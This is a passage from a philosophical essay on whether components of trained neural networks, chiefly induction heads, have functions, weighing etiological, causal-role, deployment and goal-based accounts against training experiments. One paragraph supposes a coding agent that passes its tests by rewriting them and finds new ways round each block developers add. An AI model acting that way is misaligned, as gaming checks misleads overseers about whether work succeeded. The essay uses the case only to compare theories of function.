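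Philosophers commonly define an artifact as something that people make intentionally for a purpose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software among the candidates. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the stricter view that a thing belongs to a particular kind of artifact only if it is the successful product of an intention to make something of that kind. A language model can meet this condition, but its induction heads can't if nobody intended to make any.

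Sometimes people do intend to make such a part. The researchers who studied curve detectors in one image-recognition network set out to rebuild them in another. Cummins describes a similar case, in which a designer sees a part doing a job in one system, comes to believe that a new part like it will do the same job in a similar system, and puts it in. He says this is the nearest he can come to a case in which a part's performance is causally relevant to its presence. What the original curve detectors did helps explain why any rebuilt ones are there, but only because it led the researchers to believe that new ones would do the same.

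### What engineers have to believe

Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, says engineers assume that all the artifacts they make, and the components of those artifacts, have technical functions. This assumption is natural for a car, since somebody chose each part, but less so for a trained network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is so transparent that students in a first course often program it themselves, from the resulting network. The trained network is opaque, in the sense that nobody can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour.

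In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, Hurshman (2024) concludes that components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that disputes this conclusion, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The sundial example seems to support requiring such beliefs, since whoever installed the pointer had a belief about what it would do.

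However, the engineers' ignorance is a matter of degree. An engineer who has read about induction heads may well expect a new language model to develop some, without knowing which heads they will be. Suppose two engineers run the same training program with the same data and the same random starting weights, and get identical networks, but only one of them has heard of induction heads and expects them to form. If her expectation were enough to give the heads an intention-derived function, the heads in her network would have one and those in her colleague's would not, even though the expectation made no difference to what either engineer did.

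A defender of the belief requirement can avoid this by requiring that the belief influence the design. For example, the engineer might include a second layer of attention heads because she knows that the induction circuit needs one. Her belief then helps to explain why the network has an induction head, much as a designer's belief explains why the sundial has a pointer. But most components would then have no function, including the induction heads in every model whose developers chose the number of layers for other reasons.

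### Deployment functions

The abstract drops the requirement that engineers have beliefs about components. It starts with the whole system, which has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next token. A component then has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

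The main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures, which resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. According to the abstract, forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function. By the same reasoning, an induction head in the chatbot has the function of copying if copying helps the chatbot answer questions.

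We can't apply this definition until we know how the components enable the system to do what people want, and we learn that from an analysis under Cummins's formula (9). Cummins notes a similar dependence in biology, where we can assign a survival value to a structure only after explaining what it enables the organism to do. Deployment functions are in effect causal-role functions in which people's purposes determine which capacity we analyse, whereas in Shea's account the system's history determines this.

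Fixing the capacity in this way also stops the regress that Cummins found in theories that explain a part's function by the function of the whole. Unlike a protozoan, which may have no function, a chatbot has one because people have decided what it is for.

The components' functions would change if people changed their minds about what the system is for. Cummins accepts something similar for organisms. He thinks that if we successfully moved freshwater protozoans into salt water, we would probably say their vacuoles had lost their function, since there would be no excess water to expel. Likewise, a company that turned its chatbot into a spam filter could change what the model's attention heads are for without changing any weights.

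The definition has more trouble with conflicting purposes. Suppose one component makes the chatbot refuse to help with fraud. It has a function relative to the company's purpose, but it only hinders a swindler who wants the chatbot to write letters to his victims. If he succeeds anyway, the heads that make the letters fluent acquire the function of helping him cheat people. The definition gives equal weight to designing, deploying and using, so it doesn't settle whose purpose should prevail. Preston notes that it is hard to show that an artifact needs the intentions of any particular agent, even though there would be no artifacts without people in general. We could make every deployment function relative to a person, but the function would then depend on whose interests we choose, a complaint critics also make about Cummins's account.

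According to the abstract, one of three advantages of deployment functions is that they allow for malfunction. People's purposes determine what the system is supposed to do, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. On Cummins's account, it merely plays a different causal role. The word "characteristic" needs explaining, because as the definition is written, a component that doesn't contribute has no deployment function to fail at.

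Another advantage of the deployment account concerns representation. On many theories, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. The choice of a theory of function could therefore affect whether a pattern of activations counts as representing grapefruit or only the word "grapefruit". If training on text favoured the pattern only because it helped predict words, an etiological account might imply that it represents only the word. If a company uses the model to answer questions about fruit, the deployment account gives us a reason to say that the pattern represents the fruit itself.

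The last claimed advantage of deployment functions is that they suit what researchers want to explain. According to the abstract, people who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models, and for these purposes a component's present contribution matters more than its history. This is persuasive for predicting what a finished network will do, but less so for building the next one. Suppose a chatbot repeats a misspelled name because its induction heads copied it from earlier in the conversation. The copying interferes with what the company wants. To keep the same mistake out of the next model, a developer also needs to know that copying lowered the loss during training.

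A deployment function doesn't by itself explain why a component is there. The Romans didn't add the minerals to produce the plates. If builders kept using a recipe because their harbours lasted, the plates would help explain why later harbours contained the same minerals. But this explanation would rely on feedback from experience as well as on what the builders wanted.

People can also use a component directly. Suppose developers discover a direction in a network's activation space that tracks insulting language, and connect an alarm to it. They know what the direction does and rely on it, so it has the function of setting off the alarm, just as a stone used to sharpen knives has the function of sharpening them. This function doesn't explain why the network developed the direction.

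### Goals without a designer

On the goal-contribution account, a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. Christopher Boorse, who devised the leaking hose example, defended a version of this account in *Wright on Functions* (1976), using roughly Nagel's idea of a goal, with its tests of plasticity and persistence. For organisms, the relevant goals are survival and reproduction, so the heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to them. The hose's leak has no function because knocking out scientists isn't a goal of the hose or of anyone in the laboratory.

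Piccinini (2020), in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, also ties functions to goals, and requires that a component contribute to them regularly. Such an account easily handles the mutant bacterium that Dong and Piccinini describe, because digesting a new kind of sugar contributes to survival before natural selection has had time to act. The same would apply at the start of training. In the earlier two-unit network, unit 1 supplied a quarter of the target output before the first update. If producing that output counts as a goal, unit 1 already had a function, and training only made unit 1 perform it better.

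Cummins raises two problems for Hempel's suggestion that functions are contributions to health and survival. Both bear on the view that functions are contributions to a system's goals. In certain species of salmon, reproduction kills the fish, so their sex organs don't help them survive even when they work properly. Adding reproduction to the goals solves this problem, but the second is harder. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people get rid of harmful fat, but nobody thinks that this is its function. Similarly, one attention head's output might happen to cancel an error that another head makes. This regularly improves the network's accuracy, yet we might hesitate to call it the head's function.

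It isn't clear that a network has goals. A trained image classifier labels an image and stops, without checking the label or trying again if it is wrong. But developers now often run language models in a loop. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs tests, reads the error messages and revises the program until it passes them. It can start from many different drafts, and if someone deletes a line, it can detect the failure and repair it. By Boorse's standard, this system has the goal of passing the tests, and a head that copies variable names from earlier in the program contributes to that goal.

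The goal belongs to the model, the loop and the tests together. If we use the same weights once to complete a sentence, nothing steers the result towards an end, and the head has no function on this account unless we find a goal elsewhere. Piccinini's general definition lets artifacts have functions by contributing to the goals of organisms, so the people involved can supply the goal. The network then needs no goals of its own, and the head's function is close to a deployment function.

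The two versions disagree when an agent pursues something that nobody wants. Suppose the coding agent learns to pass its tests by rewriting them, and keeps finding new ways to do this when developers block the old ones. On Boorse's version, the components that help it rewrite the tests have the function of doing so, because they contribute to an end that the system persistently reaches. On Piccinini's version they don't, since no person or other organism has a goal that the rewriting serves. Boorse's version describes the agent's behaviour better and would be more useful to a developer trying to predict what the agent will do next.

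### Does a network maintain itself?

Organisms also differ from most artifacts in that they maintain themselves. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses this difference to define functions. On this account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organisation of a system and that organisation helps produce and maintain the part. The heart pumps the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. The system must also have distinct parts that contribute in different ways. This excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by vaporising wax and drawing in air but has no parts with separate jobs.

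The organisational account offers another reply to Cummins's argument that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence. A heart that stopped pumping would soon die, so its pumping helps to explain why it persists, without any appeal to the hearts of the animal's ancestors. The pumping doesn't explain what caused the heart to appear in the first place, which is the question Cummins asks.

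A deployed network lacks this kind of loop. Its weights are stored in a file that would last just as long if nobody ever ran the network, so nothing an induction head does helps preserve them.

Training comes closer, because with weight decay, unit 1 in the two-unit network kept its large weights only as long as it contributed to the output. However, this is only half of the loop, because unit 1's contribution doesn't maintain the training program. The program runs for the number of steps the developers set, whether or not the loss falls, on electricity and hardware that the network does nothing to supply.

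The rest of the loop could lie in a larger system, such as the company that runs the chatbot. Customers pay for good answers, and the company spends the money on servers and further training, so an induction head that improves the answers helps to maintain a company that maintains the head. But the same reasoning would make a profitable delivery van an organ of the company that owns it. The maintenance also depends on people deciding that the van or the chatbot is worth keeping, so in practice this version adds little to deployment functions.

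### Three networks with the same weights

Suppose three files contain identical weights. Training produced the first, a random number generator happened to produce the second, and a developer made the third by copying the first.

Philosophers often use examples of chance duplicates that could never exist in practice, but a small network really could be duplicated by chance. If a computer stores each of the three weights in the earlier edge detector in 8 bits, there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible files. A program that drew files at random would produce the trained one about once in that many draws, which an ordinary computer could make in seconds. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, the number of possible files has roughly 600 million digits, so in practice chance will never produce that network.

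The chance network must come from a file that the computer draws at random once and saves without testing. If someone tested each random file on the two training images and kept the first one that classified them correctly, that file would have been chosen over any that had failed before it, and its edge detector would be there partly because of what it does.

| Account | Trained network | Chance network | Copied checkpoint |
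|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Detects edges, relative to classifying the images | The same | The same |
| Wright's formula | Has a function if its effects on the loss shaped it | No function | Has the function if the original did |
| Selected-effects | Has a function only if training selected it for an effect | No function | Depends on the original and on why someone copied it |
| Deployment | Depends on what people designed it for or use it for | No function until someone uses it | Depends on what people do with the copy |
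| Goal contribution | Depends on the goals it serves | The same, if it serves the same goals | The same, if it serves the same goals |
| Organisational | No function | No function | No function |

The entries concern the edge detector inside each file. Those for the organisational account assume that we don't count a company or other larger system as the self-maintaining system.

The chance network resembles what philosophers call a swamp case, in which an object that looks just like a familiar artifact comes about by accident. Juvshik denies that such an object is an artifact of the familiar kind. If he is right, the chance network isn't an image classifier in the sense that the trained one is. Its parts might still have functions, though. The fallen stone wasn't a sundial in that sense either, yet Cummins allowed that its function was to tell the time. On the deployment account, the detector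 in the chance network gets a function as soon as somebody uses the network to classify images.

On some accounts, it matters why the checkpoint was copied. An automatic backup program copies every file, even useless ones, whereas a company that copies its best network to a thousand servers does so because the network works. On Millikan's theory, only the company's copying could give the copied detector a direct proper function. Artiga (2023), in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, argues that an artifact's function depends on both intentional and reproductive aspects. Extending his theory to components would therefore require considering what people want from the copy as well as where it came from.

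The causal-role account rightly gives the chance detector a role in explaining how its network works. All three networks classify the same images by the same steps, and a researcher who had analysed one of them could apply every result to the others. The accounts that distinguish the three networks are useful for explaining why the detector has the weights it does, such as the weight of about −0.84 on the left pixel. In the trained network, the detector's mistaken responses to the bright surface pushed that weight down. In the copy, a computer copied the value from a network in which this had happened. In the chance network, the value arose by chance. Ablating the detector would have the same effect in all three, so to find out which explanation is true of a given network, we have to look at where its weights came from.

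## Do training experiments show that components form because of what they contribute?

Researchers can find out where a network's weights came from by training the network again with something changed. They have now done this often enough, mostly to study induction heads, that we can ask whether Wright's formula holds for the components of real language models as well as for a network with two units.

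### What would count as evidence

Ablating a head after training shows what it does in the finished network. To test whether its contribution explains why the head formed, researchers have to block or alter the contribution during training and see whether the head forms anyway.

To test whether a copying head forms because copying lowers the loss, researchers can train a network in which copying doesn't lower the loss but the head is still free to affect the output. The simplest alternative, holding the head's output at zero from the first step, would stop any head from developing, whatever its job, because the error signal reaches the head's weights only through its output. The result therefore wouldn't show whether copying in particular mattered. The experiment also needs a control, since a network that gets less training signal of any kind may develop fewer heads. And researchers have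 to identify the head by something other than its benefit, such as where its attention goes, because otherwise the loss of the benefit would automatically count as the loss of the head.

Many experiments suppress a component during training and find that the network never acquires some ability. This shows that the ability depends on the component, but not that the component is there because of the ability. If we stopped an embryo from growing a heart, its blood wouldn't circulate, but Cummins could accept this and still deny that hearts are there because they circulate blood.

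### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) come closest to this standard in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two billion-parameter language models from the same random starting weights and on the same kind of text. They trained one in the usual way, but for the other they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, since an induction head could have predicted it. If "New York" has appeared once and comes up again, the model still reads the second "York", but its prediction of that token doesn't count towards the loss. This rule removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss.

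In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 0.8 on the usual test for induction heads, which measures where a head's attention goes on repeated random sequences. In the altered model, only one did. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time and the altered model 13.3 per cent. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, did so 93.5 per cent of the time, so the smaller number of tokens doesn't explain the drop. The main comparison uses one set of starting weights, though two further runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

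This is good evidence that most induction heads form because copying lowers the loss. However, the rule also penalises copying, as well as removing the reward for it. Suppose "New York" has appeared and the text now mentions New Orleans for the first time. "Orleans" counts towards the loss because "New Orleans" is a new pair, and a head that copied "York" would be wrong. At every position that still counts, if the current token has appeared before, any token that followed it then is the wrong prediction now. The altered model seems to have responded to this penalty, since six of the ten heads that scored highest on the attention test lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

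The experiment is therefore more like swapping the edge detector's targets than blocking a contribution. It still supports the claim that the heads depend on their effects, since reversing the sign of the effect changed what many of them did. But it doesn't show how many induction heads would form if copying neither helped nor hurt.

To explain why some heads still matched repeated tokens, Şahin and colleagues suggest that heads which mark each position with the previous token are useful for other reasons, such as joining word fragments, and that later heads can pick up these marks without being trained to copy. To test this, they fed the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into a model with random weights. The highest score on the attention test rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still low, but the heads that responded most were among those that scored highest at the end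 of ordinary training. The starting weights therefore help to explain which heads become induction heads, as in the two-unit example, while the reward for copying explains why the network ends up with so many strong ones.

Results from the altered model also bear on the larger function that Olsson and colleagues proposed for induction heads. On 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the text, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries paired with their capitals, it did about as well as the ordinary model, with an average accuracy of 19.5 per cent against 20.6. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. These abilities therefore don't depend on a full set of induction heads.

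### Which texts build an induction head

Researchers can also change the data instead of the loss. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example affected a given head's score, using models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated the stretch of training in which induction heads normally appear. When they ignored the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, the heads appeared later or more weakly. Adding extra copies of those examples made the heads appear sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random examples had no such effect.

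The researchers chose the examples for their estimated effect on the head, so removing them unsurprisingly slowed its development. Their content is more informative. Many were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Copying is very useful for predicting such text, and the examples affected other induction heads in the same model much more than other kinds of head. Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model write programs that generated new text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text raised the heads' scores at the end of the interval by about 10 to 16 per cent in the four models tested.

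This again suggests that the component depends on what it contributes, but less directly than the experiment on the loss. Ignoring a page of XML removes the reward for copying, but also everything else the model could have learned from that page. Şahin and colleagues kept the repetitions in the text and changed only whether predicting them counted toward the loss.

The influential examples also affected the speed of development more than the final result. With or without them, the heads eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples during the critical period. So no particular set of texts explains why the model has induction heads. Repetition is common enough in ordinary text that almost any large sample will reward copying. But Şahin and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Murfet in which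 giving certain tokens more or less weight could prevent induction heads from forming at all in a model with 3 million parameters.

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that strengthening the heads raised the model's in-context learning score and weakening them lowered it, which they take as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis. The score measures how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, and Şahin and colleagues found that this improvement comes largely from copying. When they measured the improvement only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump and did no better than the altered one. This is probably why Chen, Luo and Pan's result seems to conflict with the results on the 34 tasks. The data experiments are therefore strong evidence that induction heads help with copying in context, but much weaker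 evidence that they help with the rest of in-context learning.

### Components that need other components

An induction head is useless until an earlier head has marked each position with the previous token, and those marks may be of little use until something reads them. If components form because of what they contribute, it is puzzling how either head starts to form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* using a method they call clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

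Their networks had two layers of attention heads and learned to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, followed by a third character to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could succeed only by finding the matching character earlier in the sequence and copying its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time, because the network was in effect guessing between the two labels, and then rose quickly to almost 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

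The group explains the delay with a small model in which several quantities have to be right together. Using single numbers instead of their vectors, let the output be a × b × c, let the target be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The signal that drives a is then

−∂L/∂a = (1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the signal for a is about 0.01, so a hardly changes. If we clamp c at 1, the signal rises to about 0.1, and if we also clamp b at 1, it rises to 0.9. The value of a is still 0.1, but a small increase in it now changes the output 100 times as much.

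The network behaved in much the same way. The rapid improvement normally took about 200,000 training steps, but it took about 75,000 when the researchers supplied the first layer's work ready-made. When they supplied everything except copying the label to the output, copying improved smoothly from the start. They conclude that marking positions, finding the match, and copying the label have to develop together.

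These experiments show mainly that components depend on one another. They also support the view that components form because of what they contribute, since clamping the other parts changed how much a component could contribute, and its growth changed accordingly. The heads can get started because random starting weights give every part a little of its eventual ability, so each part gets a weak training signal that grows as the others improve.

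Singh and colleagues also asked whether any particular head was needed. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree, and ablating any one of them after training lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The researchers then trained the network eight more times, each time with only one second-layer head switched on. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the eight together, so the heads are functional equivalents, like the two units in the earlier example. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full network, which fits the idea of a race. But the order of the others did not match, so a head's speed alone isn't enough to predict its rank in the full network.

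Timing matters too, because the parts of the circuit depend on one another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes training runs that gave extra weight to the data that induction heads help to predict. Adding the weight during the period when the heads normally develop made them form as early as step 5,000, whereas in the ordinary run their score peaked at about step 9,000. Adding it too early delayed the heads or left the network without stable ones. A likely reason is that rewarding copying before the other parts are ready strengthens whatever else helps on that data, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

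### Blocking the signal from later use

A head that marks positions contributes later in the text, when another head reads the marks, so the loss on later tokens has to change the weights that produced the earlier activations. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) introduced myopic training, which prevents this. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve prediction of the next token.

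Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, applied this to a task much like induction. The first half of each sequence was random. The second half consisted of tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To do well, a network has to mark which tokens came after an "A", but these marks don't help it predict the next token in the random first half. Two-layer networks with myopic training never formed the circuit or learned the task. This experiment meets much of the standard, because it leaves the later layer free to use the marks and only prevents their usefulness from shaping the weights that make them.

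The result was different for simple grammar. In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so it removed something important. Yet information about parts of speech and grammatical relations was about as easy to read from the activations as it was after ordinary training. The signal from later tokens therefore can't explain why the models represent these properties. Representing them probably helps to predict the next word directly.

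Rofin and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They traced how much each source of training signal contributed to the model's representation of the board. For squares that made no difference to the next move, the signal from predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero. Later moves supplied some of the signal. The largest part came from positions in the move sequence where the same information was useful, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A component may therefore be present at one position because of what it does at another.

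They call most research on trained networks "teleological" because it concerns a feature's role in the finished algorithm, and they contrast it with their own developmental approach. But that research is closer to Cummins's kind of analysis, and their own question, how the training signal produced the feature, is the one about why the feature is present.

### Attention that follows grammar

Strong evidence that a component is important can still leave its origin unexplained, as an experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) shows. The experiment used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its heads come to attend from a word to grammatically related words, such as from a noun to the adjective that describes it. The researchers added a term to the loss that penalised this attention, or rewarded it when they reversed the sign.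 They tested the model's grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which was acceptable, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps, and the loss shown excludes the added term.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
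| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training made the model worse at both tasks, so some of its grammatical ability depends on this kind of attention. This is better evidence than ablation after training would be, because the model could have learned another way to do the tasks during training and only partly did. But the penalty applied to the attention whether or not it was useful, so the experiment doesn't test whether the heads form because they are useful.

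In ordinary training, the pattern appeared abruptly and performance on the grammar test improved shortly afterwards, so that improvement can't explain why the pattern first appeared. But the loss began to fall steeply at the same time as the pattern emerged, so the attention may have been helping with easier predictions from the beginning. Researchers could test this by leaving the words that this attention helps to predict out of the loss, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying.

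The remaining rows are also evidence against a simple link between the pattern's presence and its benefit. Forcing the model to have more of the pattern made its predictions much worse. Briefly suppressing the pattern at the start of training slightly improved them, although that advantage faded with longer training. The researchers think that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner when the pattern is suppressed. If the suppression lasted until the model had learned that strategy, the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention never happened. Whether a component forms can therefore depend on what the network has already learned as well as on how useful the component would be.

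### A strategy that appears and then fades

A component's contribution can also change because other parts of the network develop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, returned to the character task but kept each character's label the same throughout training. The network could now produce the right label either by copying it from the matching example in the sequence or by remembering it.

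To see which it was doing, the researchers swapped the two labels in a test sequence. The network would then give the swapped label if it relied on the examples and the old label if it relied on memory. Early in training it gave the swapped label, but later it gave the old one. By then it had learned which label belonged to each character, but it still had to find that label somewhere in the sequence and copy it to the output.

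The induction heads in the second layer survived this change. Replacing a network's second layer with the one from the end of training made little difference to its behaviour at any stage after the earliest. The switch came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The second-layer heads still found and copied a label, but the change in the first layer led them to a different one. On Cummins's account, each head still has the capacity to copy what it attends to, but an adequate analysis of how the network labels characters has to cite that capacity at a different point in the explanation.

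These heads may exist partly because they contribute to both strategies, using the examples and relying on memory, rather than having formed for one job and later acquired another. A network trained on data where only the examples could help struggled to learn at all, but it learned quickly once given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. The memory strategy was apparently helping to build the heads before it became dominant.

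Singh and colleagues also tested why the early strategy, following the examples, disappeared. It required the network to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas remembered labels never varied. When the researchers made the matching drawings identical, the early strategy persisted. This shows that its survival depended on what it contributed, since it lasted when the data made it as good as its rival. However, they measured persistence by the network's behaviour and not head by head. The competition also differed from that between the kittens' synapses, because no head dropped out and the first-layer heads that had served the losing strategy changed their roles.

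### Reuse and leftovers

Similar changes seem to occur in larger models. In the paper that compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, some function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. That evidence is correlational. Function-vector heads also developed, and mattered for the tasks, in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without the reward for copying, so they apparently don't have to start as induction heads.

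Later training can also reuse components that formed during earlier training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) concerns heads that help sway a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by attending to a hint, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. Models that had only learned to predict text, before any further training to make them useful as assistants, already contained heads that attended strongly to the hinted letter. If the further training only adjusted these heads, their role in swaying an assistant's answers doesn't explain why they first formed. But the researchers measured only attention in the earlier models and didn't intervene on individual heads there, so the heads may not yet have had the same effect on answers.

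A component can also remain after it has stopped contributing. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) studies units in image-recognition networks that respond mainly to one class of image, such as zebras. These units appear within the first few passes through the data, then become less common without disappearing. Ranadive calls the ones that remain "vestigial remains of early training". Ablating class-selective units early in training harms the network. Suppressing them from the start makes training less successful, but suppressing them later has little effect on final accuracy.

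If that is right, someone who looked only at the finished network would find units that contribute almost nothing and might conclude that they never did. The etiological accounts could give these units a function based on what they did early in training, but the experiments don't yet justify this. They show that successful training depends on the units, and Ranadive leaves open how the units help. To show that the units formed because they helped, researchers would have to remove the benefit of responding to a single class and check whether the units still appeared.

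## Which components are there for some other reason?

A leftover unit may once have contributed something, but other components may never have been there because of what they contribute, even if the finished network uses them. Biologists sometimes call such parts spandrels, after the tapering spaces left between neighboring arches when builders set a dome on round arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect chose the arches to make room for them. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used this example to warn biologists against assuming that a useful trait is there because it is useful.

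In *Biofunctions*, Millikan discusses an example from Darwin, the sutures, or seams, between the bones of a human baby's skull. Sutures make birth easier, but birds and reptiles have them too, and they only have to break out of an egg. The sutures therefore probably result from the way skulls develop. A full explanation of human birth has to cite them, so they have a function in Cummins's sense, but on Millikan's theory easing birth is not their proper function. Similarly, blushing depends on the colour of blood, but blood isn't red so that people can blush. Millikan thinks that parts taken over in this way are exceptions, and that otherwise the functions worth citing to explain how an organism works are roughly the ones for which selection favoured its parts.

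A useful part of a network is less likely to remain a pure by-product. Suppose a unit responds to edges by chance, and a later weight v starts to pass its output on. Once v is no longer zero, an error signal reaches the unit, so training adjusts the unit's incoming weights too. Unless those weights are frozen or no error remains, training will generally reshape the unit according to what it contributes. We therefore have to ask separately why a component first appeared and why it has its present form.

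### Units that prefer faces before training

Effects on the loss can't explain the origin of a component that exists before training starts. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet, an image-recognition network, random weights and looked for such components. They showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, all matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last of the five layers they examined, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

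With so many units, about 43 could pass the group's threshold by luck even if none had a real preference for faces. But the units also preferred faces in four sets of images that the group hadn't used to find them. A simple classifier given only the responses of 465 face-selective units detected faces about as well as one given the responses of the whole layer. Such units were very rare in the first two layers, which suggests that a preference for faces requires several rounds of random combination. The group also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 other categories, mostly ones with a simple and distinctive shape. According to KAIST, the group's university in Korea, a related study by Gwangsu Kim and colleagues (2021), *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, concerns units that respond most to a particular number of items.

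A more recent study casts doubt on how robust these preferences are. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, required a much larger difference between a unit's responses to its preferred category and to every other category, then checked the preference on separate images. Units selective for faces, bodies and scenes emerged reliably in 36 trained networks, but none of 20 untrained networks met the standard. With a looser threshold, some units in untrained networks qualified, but their preferences didn't consistently carry over to new images. It seems safe to conclude that random weights can produce weak preferences, but strong ones usually need training.

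On an etiological account, a face-selective unit in an untrained network has no function, since nothing it does has affected its weights. On the causal-role account, whether the unit has a function depends on which capacity is being explained. The untrained network can't recognise anything on its own, so there is no capacity for the unit to help explain. But the network and the added classifier together can detect faces, and the unit has a function relative to that capacity.

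Training could build on these early preferences or replace them. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on photographs with almost no faces, its face units became less selective. The same happened after training on the standard ImageNet photographs, which include faces but have no face category. Selectivity rose only when the group added its own face images to the training set, and even then the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones. Baek and colleagues infer that training sharpens the strongly selective units and eliminates the weak ones. However, their figures compare the units that were face-selective before training with those that were afterwards, and these may not be the same units.

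*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) describes a study that followed individual units in a network as it learned to judge numbers. In each layer, only 3 to 17 per cent of the units that were selective for a particular number before training still preferred that number afterwards. Ablating the units that had kept their preference made no difference to performance, while ablating all the others reduced it. The early preferences therefore apparently explain little about how this network does its task after training. Someone could test whether the same is true for faces by giving the face-selective units new random incoming weights before training and checking whether equally good face units develop elsewhere.

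A by-product can also arise during training for something else. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, studied a network trained to recognise objects but not trained on numbers. Some of its units responded most to empty images, and progressively less as the number of items increased. Removing these units specifically impaired the network's judgements of zero, so they have a causal role in those judgements, although object training never rewarded the network for judging numbers. On an etiological account, any function they have must be something they did for object recognition.

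### Interpretable directions in random language models

Language models raise a similar problem, because researchers often identify their components automatically. They train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection. They then give a language model passages in which a given direction is active, and it generates an explanation of what the direction tracks. Researchers score the explanation by checking whether a language model can use it to predict which tokens activate the direction.

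Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of them with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones. As a control, they replaced each token's usual input with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to near chance, so the method detects something real in the random models.

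In the random models, the directions seem to detect mostly the tokens themselves. A typical direction responded to one token or a few, however deep the layer. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. A direction that is active whenever "heron" occurs can exist in a random model because the input contains "heron" and random weights don't erase the differences between words. Heap and colleagues don't settle whether random networks only preserve this structure or also amplify it.

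Heap and colleagues emphasise that sparse autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones, but their result shows that a clear label for a direction is not evidence that training produced it. If a similar direction exists in the random version, we don't need the model's training to explain why it first appeared. But the trained model may use the direction, for example if a later head copies information about which token occurred. The direction would then have a function on the causal-role account, much as the sutures do in an explanation of birth. To show that training retained the direction for this contribution, researchers would have to stop the later use from affecting the earlier weights and see whether the direction faded or changed.

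### Units that respond to unrelated things

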